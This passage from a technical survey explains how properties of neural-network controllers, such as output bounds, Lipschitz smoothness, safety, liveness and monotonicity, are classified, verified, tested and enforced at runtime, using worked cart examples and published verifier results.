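Tools meant to produce proofs can also be wrong. The α,β-CROWN team contributed 50 problems and hid a counterexample in each. Their own tool found all 50, but NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of the false properties as proved, and CORA did so for 18. Kaulen and colleagues note that any such result probably indicates a bug in the verifier, so it is worth checking a critical bound with a second tool.

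### Proving a limit and imposing one

An engineer can impose a limit on the actions directly. Clipping the output to [−1, 1] guarantees the bound for every real input, whatever the network computes. A saturating output layer, such as tanh, has the same effect because tanh always lies between −1 and 1. Both methods work on networks of any size without a verifier.

Proving a bound on a controller's actions provides information about the controller without changing it. If the proved range lies within the clip's limits, the clip never changes an action, so any earlier results about the unclipped controller remain valid. A clip can also hide a fault, because someone who records only the clipped actions cannot tell whether the network's output was 1.1 or 50.

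Clipping changes the closed loop, so it can invalidate other guarantees. A proof that the unclipped controller reaches its goal does not apply to the clipped one. Including the clip in the system that the verifier checks avoids this problem. α,β-CROWN supports both clipping and tanh, so it can analyse a controller together with its limits.

### How a limit can make the goal unreachable

Suppose the cart is again on a track that slopes away from zero on both sides, this time with

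x' = 1.5x + u.

Without a limit on the action, u = −1.5x brings the cart to 0 in one step from anywhere. With |u| ≤ 1, no controller can bring the cart back from a position beyond 2. The best available action at a positive x is −1, which leads to 1.5x − 1. Subtracting 2 from both sides gives

x' − 2 = 1.5(x − 2).

The cart's distance beyond 2 therefore grows by at least half at every step. From 2.1, even full force toward 0 leads to 2.15, 2.225 and so on, and the cart enters the unsafe region |x| ≥ 11 by the twelfth step. At exactly 2, full force toward 0 only holds the cart in place. From 1.9, the same force moves the cart inward, slowly at first, and the cart can reach 0 in eight steps.

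If the permitted starts are |x| ≤ 10, no controller can satisfy safety or liveness under the action limit of 1. Recovering from 10 requires an action larger than 5, because the slope alone adds 0.5 × 10 to the cart's distance. Actuator limits are often physical, like the maximum thrust in the docking task, so the designer may have to restrict the starting states instead of raising the limit.

### Bounds over part of the input space

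A bound can also cover only the part of the input space where a tighter limit makes sense. Aurora sometimes lowers its sending rate in excellent network conditions, so Amir and colleagues looked for a limit on how much it can lower the rate there.

Their tool finds this limit by binary search. It starts with an output range from a very low number, −M, up to 0, and uses the verifier to check whether any input that counts as excellent gives an output at or below the midpoint. If so, the lowest output is in the lower half of the range; otherwise, it is in the upper half. The tool repeats this on that half until the range is narrower than a chosen precision.

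The same search works on the two-ReLU network, whose lowest output is −2.2. Starting with the range −10 to 0, the verifier finds no output at or below −5 or −2.5, but it does find outputs at or below −1.25, −1.875 and −2.1875. After these five queries, the lowest output must lie between −2.5 and −2.1875. Each query halves the range, so ten are enough for a precision of 0.01. The starting value −M must be lower than any possible output, which takes one more query to check.

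For Aurora, the search took a few seconds. Amir and colleagues describe the result as a guaranteed limit on the undesirable decrease but do not report its value. The limit applies to a single decision, so repeated small decreases could still add up. A rate that falls by 1% a hundred times ends at about 37% of its original value. The liveness result described earlier rules out a long series of decreases in excellent conditions, because at least one of any two consecutive decisions raises the rate. But the two results together do not prove that the rate grows overall, since each increase could be smaller than the decrease before it. Proving overall growth would also require a lower limit on the increases.

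The search can also start from a limit on the output and look for the inputs for which it holds. For poor network conditions, Amir and colleagues required Aurora to lower its rate, fixed the highest sending ratio to consider, and searched for the lowest ratio the range could include without violating the requirement. Binary search works here because narrowing the range of inputs can never create a new violation.

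Proofs that cover many inputs can also show how widespread a fault is. Amir and colleagues examined DeepRM, a learned controller that chooses which queued job a computer cluster should start next. Earlier work had found cases where DeepRM scored starting a job above waiting even though the cluster had no free resources, but these could have been rare exceptions. Amir and colleagues proved that, when all five jobs in the queue are identical, DeepRM scores "start job 2" above "wait" whatever share of the cluster's processors and memory is in use. The proof, which took a few seconds, showed that the fault occurs whenever the cluster is full and the five jobs are identical.

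## Do the four types form a sound classification?

The four types do not form a strict classification, because some properties belong to two of them and others to none. They may still be useful if knowing a property's type helps an engineer decide how to check it.

### Four questions about each type

The table compares the types by what a violation consists of, whether a proof needs a model of the plant, whether a finite recording can refute the property, and how an engineer can enforce it while the controller runs. Smoothness has two rows because the answers for Lipschitz limits and step limits differ.

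| Property | A violation consists of | Plant model needed | Finite recording can refute it | Enforcement while running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal bound | one input | no | yes | clip the action |
| Lipschitz limit | two inputs | no | yes | compare with all earlier inputs |
| Step limit | a finite beginning of a run | usually | yes | limit the rate of change |
| Safety | a finite beginning of a run | yes | yes | override unsafe actions |
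| Liveness | a whole run | yes | no | only through a deadline or a measure of progress |

Proving a step limit usually requires a plant model, because the proof depends on how far the input can move in one step. No model is needed when the controller's actions already lie in a narrow range. For example, actions between −1 and 1 never differ by more than 2.

A recording of the closed loop contains only the inputs that its runs produce. To refute a universal bound or a Lipschitz limit at other inputs, a tester has to feed those inputs to the controller directly.

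### What finite tests can show

A recording of a million steps in which the cart never reaches its goal of 0 does not refute liveness, because the cart could still reach 0 on the next step. Refuting liveness also requires some knowledge of how the system works. Suppose the controller is u = −sign(x), which outputs −1 at every positive position, +1 at every negative one and 0 at 0. From 0.5 the cart moves to −0.5 and then back to 0.5. Its next position depends only on its current one, so it will alternate between the two forever. The same three positions would not refute liveness if the controller had memory or if wind could push the cart.

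Testers therefore usually replace "eventually" with a deadline. Even then, no number of successful runs proves a property for infinitely many starting states. They can only support an upper limit on how often violations happen. If each run independently violates the property with probability p, then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3/n, this is about e⁻³, or 5%. After n runs without a violation, testers can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most about 3/n. For 1,000 runs the limit is 0.3%, and supporting a limit of one in a million takes about three million runs.

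This reasoning requires the tests to draw starting states as they arise in use, and it doesn't cover anything that happens after the recorded runs end. It also concerns how often a system fails, not whether it can fail. With the faulty cart controller, starts just below 10 go past 10 but turn back before reaching 11, so only a start at exactly 10 becomes unsafe. A random start has probability 0 of being exactly 10, so the failure rate for safety is 0 even though the safety property is false. The failure rate for liveness is one in 2,000, so testers would need about 6,000 random starts for a 95% chance of finding a liveness failure.

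Testing can prove a property if there are few enough possible inputs to test them all. *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) examines a preliminary network for a cooling tower at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The network chooses the tower's operating mode and fan speed from three temperatures. Rounding these to one decimal place left 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 combinations within the permitted ranges, and testing all of them took 288 seconds. With six such temperatures, the same procedure would take about two and a half years.

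### Enforcing a property while the controller runs

Clipping enforces a universal bound without knowledge of the plant. A rate limiter does the same for a step limit by moving the action towards the controller's choice by at most a fixed amount per step.

A rate limiter does not enforce a Lipschitz limit and can destroy one. Suppose a limiter lets the cart's action change by at most 0.2 per step, starting from 0. A cart that starts at 4 gets an action of −0.2 there, while one that starts at 10 has built up to the full −1 by the time it passes 4. The action at a given position now depends on how the cart got there, so the controller no longer has a Lipschitz constant as a function of position. The limiter also delays braking, so the cart that starts at 10 now overshoots zero and reaches position −1 before it comes back.

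In principle, a device could enforce a Lipschitz limit by storing every earlier input and action. If the action at position 4 was −1 and the limit is 0.5, the action at position 3 must lie between −1.5 and −0.5. Each stored pair gives such an interval. If the stored pairs respect the limit and the action is a single number, the intervals always share at least one point, so the device can always find a permitted action. But its memory would grow without end, and its actions would depend on the order in which the inputs arrived.

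Enforcing safety requires a model of the plant. Marzari and colleagues describe systems that use a certificate to modify or reject the controller's proposed actions. They add that one version, called shielding, has so far worked mainly in small systems with finitely many states. For the cart, the device can adjust each action so that −10 ≤ x + u ≤ 10. Applied to the faulty controller, this prevents the step from 10 to 11. But consider a cart that starts at 9.995, which would alternate safely between 9.995 and 10.995 without the device. It now moves to 10 and stays there, which is safe but still fails liveness, because the controller keeps proposing +1 and the device keeps reducing it to 0.

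A device can't enforce liveness by waiting for a violation, because it can never observe one. It can set a deadline instead. If the cart has not reached its goal after 50 steps, the device can hand control to the original controller, which needs at most 13 more steps from anywhere in |x| ≤ 10. Together with the safety override, this guarantees that the cart reaches its goal within 63 steps. The deadline is stricter than liveness requires, so the device may interrupt a slow controller that would have reached the goal by itself.

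### Are bounds and smoothness only kinds of safety?

By Alpern and Schneider's definitions, "every action lies between −1 and 1" and "successive actions differ by at most 0.5" are both safety properties of runs. Their decomposition theorem shows that every property of single runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, so no third basic type is needed. The theorem does not cover a Lipschitz limit, which is a 2-safety property, but 2-safety is closely related to safety. On this view, the four types reduce to two, with some special cases of safety listed separately.

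The objection is correct about the definitions, but a universal bound requires more than the matching safety property. Suppose the cart's controller clips its action only when |x| ≤ 10. Every run from a permitted start keeps its actions between −1 and 1, so the safety property holds, but the controller violates the universal bound because it outputs −500 at x = 1,000.

The better defence of the four types is practical. Suppose someone moves the cart to the sloping track, where x' = 1.5x + u. The original controller still has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 and its actions still lie between −1 and 1, so the proofs of both properties remain valid. But the safety and liveness proofs no longer apply, and both of those properties are now false, since a cart at 10 moves to 14.

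Seshia's slides on formal specification make a similar distinction. They list safety, liveness and stability as properties of whole systems, and robustness, monotonicity and fairness as properties of a learned component. An engineer can prove a universal bound by giving a verifier the network alone. Proving safety also requires a plant model and usually an invariant, and proving liveness requires a measure of progress as well. It would be correct to call smoothness and universal bounds safety properties, but doing so would hide these differences.

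### Controllers that fail one requirement at a time

If the four requirements were independent, a controller could fail any one of them and still meet the other three. The table shows whether variants of the cart's controller can do this. As in the first section, the Lipschitz constant must be at most 0.5 and actions must lie between −1 and 1 for every real x.

| Controller | Safety | Liveness | Smoothness | Universal bound |
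|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.5x, clipped to [−1, 1] | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| u = 0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| u = −x, clipped to [−1, 1] | yes | yes | no | yes |
| u = −0.5x, not clipped | yes | yes | yes | no |
| u = −sign(x) | yes | no | no | yes |
| u = −x, not clipped | yes | yes | no | no |

The controller u = 0 fails only liveness, because the cart never moves. It has the smallest possible Lipschitz constant and the tightest possible bound.

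With u = −sign(x), the cart reaches its goal only if it starts within 0.1 of a whole number, which is true of one start in five. From 3.05, for example, it goes to 2.05, 1.05 and 0.05. From the remaining four in five starts, it ends up jumping back and forth across zero.

The unclipped controller u = −x has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it would count as smooth under a slightly looser limit. But at position 10 its action is −10, ten times the bound in magnitude. The cart then moves to 0, so the next action is 0, a change of 10 in one step. This is consistent with the Lipschitz constant because the position also changes by 10.

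No row shows a controller that fails only safety, because for this cart smoothness and liveness together imply safety. Under a Lipschitz limit of 0.5, the actions of two carts differ by at most half the distance between them, so the cart on the right is still on the right after one step. If a cart at 10 did not move left at its first step, the same argument applied to its successive positions shows that it would never move left, and so would never reach the goal. Liveness therefore requires a cart at 10 to move left and, likewise, a cart at −10 to move right. Carts that start between these two stay between them, so none leaves |x| ≤ 10.

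That result depends on this task. Suppose positions within 0.1 of 5 are also unsafe, and no run may start there. The original controller then fails only safety, because a cart that starts at 10 stops at exactly 5 on its way to the goal. The types are therefore independent in general, but a designer who checks several requirements on one plant may find that some of them follow from the others.

### Monotonicity

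A controller is monotone if raising an input never moves its action against a stated direction. For the cart, a higher position should never produce a higher action. Showing a violation takes two inputs, as it does for a Lipschitz limit, but monotonicity restricts the direction of a change in action, not its size. The controller u = −sign(x) meets the cart's monotonicity requirement but has no Lipschitz constant, while u = 0.5x has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5 but violates the requirement and pushes the cart away from its goal.

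The usual definition of monotonicity changes one input and holds the others fixed. Boetius and Leue require that a chosen output not rise when a chosen input rises, but their formula lets the other inputs change at the same time. If two situations agree on the chosen input and differ elsewhere, neither output may exceed the other, so the two must be equal. Only a network whose chosen output ignores all the other inputs could satisfy this.

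Lopez-Miguel and colleagues avoided comparing two inputs by fixing one reference point and checking whether the cooling tower's mode ever changed when all three temperatures were higher than at that point. This is a step-wise property, so an ordinary network verifier could check it in less than a second, and it found a counterexample. But the check covers only that reference point. For robustness, they did compare two inputs, by having their model checker run the control program for two successive cycles and comparing the modes it chose.

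### "Some input produces this output"

All four types forbid something for every input or every run. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also checked whether at least one input produces a fan speed in a given range, such as 20% to 60%, and whether each operating mode has at least one input that selects it. If a mode had no such input, the design would probably contain an error.

Fink and colleagues explain how to check this with a verifier that handles only "for every input" properties. They have the verifier check the opposite claim, that every input gives a fan speed outside the range. If it proves that claim, the desired property is false. If it finds a counterexample, the desired property is true, because that input gives a speed in the range.

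This reverses the roles of testing and proof, because one successful test establishes the property, while refuting it requires a proof about all inputs. The property resembles liveness in this respect, although it involves neither time nor a plant.

It also changes how to read a table of results. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report counterexamples for five of their six kinds of property, all except the check for numerical overflow. For the modes and fan speeds, a counterexample shows that the network can produce the output in question, as it should. A counterexample to monotonicity, or to the rule that the fan must run at 60% to 100% in ventilation mode, shows a fault. Counterexamples to robustness were expected, because a controller with several modes has to switch somewhere, and they show where it does.

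Properties of this kind help exclude trivial controllers. For example, the cart controller u = 0 meets the safety, smoothness and bound requirements but fails the property "some position produces an action of at least 0.5".

### Comparing actions across a range of states

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, treat robustness and monotonicity as two cases of one form:

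f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for every x in X and every permitted change s.

Here f compares the two actions and d is a tolerance. For robustness, f is the size of the difference, and every input may change slightly in either direction. For an action that should rise with one input, f is π(x) − π(x + s), and the only change allowed is an increase in that input.

They contrast this with earlier checks around fixed inputs. Amir and colleagues had already proved properties over ranges of inputs, such as the fault in DeepRM, but in those checks the engineers named the wrong action in advance. Here neither action is known in advance, which makes the property awkward to check for a controller that picks the highest-scoring option. Zangooei and colleagues therefore check each pair of actions separately. Pensieve, the video-streaming controller, has six resolutions, and six pairs represent a drop of three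 or more levels. For each pair, a verifier looks for an input that makes the first copy of the network choose the higher resolution and the second copy the lower one. If it proves that no such input exists for any of the six pairs, the property holds exactly.

A Lipschitz limit on the network's scores would not give the same guarantee. If the scores for two very different actions are 0.50 and 0.49, a small change in the scores can reverse their order. Zangooei and colleagues found an example in CMARS, a controller that assigns radio capacity to groups of mobile users. With few users and little traffic, it allocated 3 units, but changing its inputs by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the allocation to 29.

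They also tested a retrained copy of Aurora with nine inputs. Three verifiers proved that small changes in measurements could not reverse its decision from clearly raising the sending rate to clearly lowering it, as long as each input stayed within the middle 70% of its range. Over the full ranges, one verifier found a violation and the other two ran out of time. Two monotonicity properties gave the same pattern. The middle 70% of all nine ranges makes up only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of the input space by volume, and the violations lay outside that region.

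Versions of Pensieve from later in training mostly had fewer violations than early ones, but some proofs that succeeded for one version failed for the next. Two versions of different sizes earned nearly the same reward, but about 45% fewer questions remained undecided for the smaller one.

Smoothness is thus one of a larger family of properties. Zangooei and colleagues note that f could also compare two different controllers, for example to find states where a new one differs sharply from a trusted one. They also note that a controller with a constant output can satisfy both robustness and monotonicity, so these checks are useful only for a controller that already performs well.

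### Probabilities

"The cart reaches its goal with probability 1" describes the probability distribution over runs, not a set of acceptable runs. In the example with random gusts, a run that never reaches the goal is possible but has probability 0, so one such run would not contradict the claim. Similarly, a finite number of runs can make a limit on the failure rate very implausible but cannot strictly refute it, because even a hundred failures in a row are possible at a rate of 0.1%.

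In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues classify fairness and average-case robustness as probabilistic hyperproperties, since both depend on many executions and how often each occurs. Demographic parity, one form of fairness, requires each decision to have the same probability whatever the values of sensitive attributes.

Because Aurora's controller samples its actions, a proof about its network's outputs does not show that its sending rate is steady. The network outputs an average, and the controller draws each action from a normal distribution around it, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Zangooei and colleagues count a reversal if the average goes from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25. The sampled action then goes from positive to negative at least 48% of the time, somewhat more often than the 40% they state. But even if the average stayed at 0.25,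 two independent samples would go from positive to negative 21% of the time.

### Other ways to classify properties

Fink and colleagues call a property static if it concerns a single evaluation of the network, and temporal if it involves feedback from the plant. The distinction helps identify which tools can check a property, since standard network verifiers handle only static ones. In their comparison of methods, searching for counterexamples scales best but can't prove that a property holds or handle feedback. Model checking can prove properties and handle feedback, but it scales worst.

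The division into temporal and static properties puts safety and liveness in one class, although their proofs differ. It puts universal bounds and Lipschitz limits in the other, although checking a universal bound takes one copy of the network and checking a Lipschitz limit takes two. The border between the classes is also not sharp. Fink and colleagues note that some temporal properties can become static ones, as with an inductive invariant. A static property can also describe a trend over time if the controller's input contains a history. Zangooei and colleagues give the example of a rule that a sender should slow down when bandwidth falls, except when all the earlier measurements were rising.

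A property's notation does not determine its type. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, require a network to steer left for every image in a set of left turns. They write this with the temporal operator "always", applied to the smallest and largest steering values over the set. Those two values are fixed numbers, so the operator adds nothing and the property is static.

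Marzari and colleagues classify verification methods more than properties, by whether a method is formal or probabilistic, whether it covers one step or several, and how strong its guarantee is. Only three of the methods in their table cover several steps, which shows a gap in the field. The table also separates methods that return a yes or no from those that map all the inputs on which a controller fails. On a vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method mapped the whole failing region in 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic one covered 90.5% of it in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. The four types cannot express this difference, because both methods check the same property. However, the first and third of the criteria overlap, since a probabilistic method nearly always gives a probabilistic guarantee.

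In 2018 Seshia and colleagues listed ten kinds of specification for neural networks and said plainly that the kinds overlap. Besides robustness, monotonicity and temporal requirements, the list includes:

- semantic invariance, where certain changes to the input must leave the output the same, such as moving a car within an image;
- assumptions about the distribution of inputs;
- coverage, meaning how thoroughly a set of tests exercises the network;
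- requirements on the training algorithm itself.

The last three are not properties of a trained controller. Unlike the four types, a list organised by purpose helps engineers remember to state them. Such a list is less useful for choosing a proof method, so Seshia and colleagues also sort their kinds of property by whether revealing a violation takes one execution or several. They say that properties of pairs are in theory not much harder to check than ordinary safety properties. The undecided cases for Pensieve and Aurora suggest that these properties are still hard to check in practice over wide input ranges.

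Manna and Pnueli's classes also distinguish how often something good has to happen. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a robot in an office building. The robot must visit two offices again and again (recurrence), stay out of the conference room when it is busy (safety) and visit the break room at least once (guarantee). The four types would put both kinds of visit under liveness, although a finite recording can confirm only the visit to the break room.

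Sorting properties by whether they are static or temporal, and by how many executions a violation requires, gives a more orderly classification than the four types. An execution here is one evaluation of the controller or one finite recording of a run.

| | One execution can refute it | Two executions can refute it | No finite number can refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | universal bound | Lipschitz limit, monotonicity | some input produces a given fan speed |
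| Closed loop | safety, step limit | two carts that start close together stay close | liveness, a limit on the failure rate |

The last column assumes infinitely many possible inputs or runs. Smoothness occupies two cells in this arrangement, which explains why a rate limiter can enforce one form of smoothness and destroy the other. The four types don't include the property in the cell for pairs of runs, but the cart has it, because the distance between two carts never grows from one step to the next.
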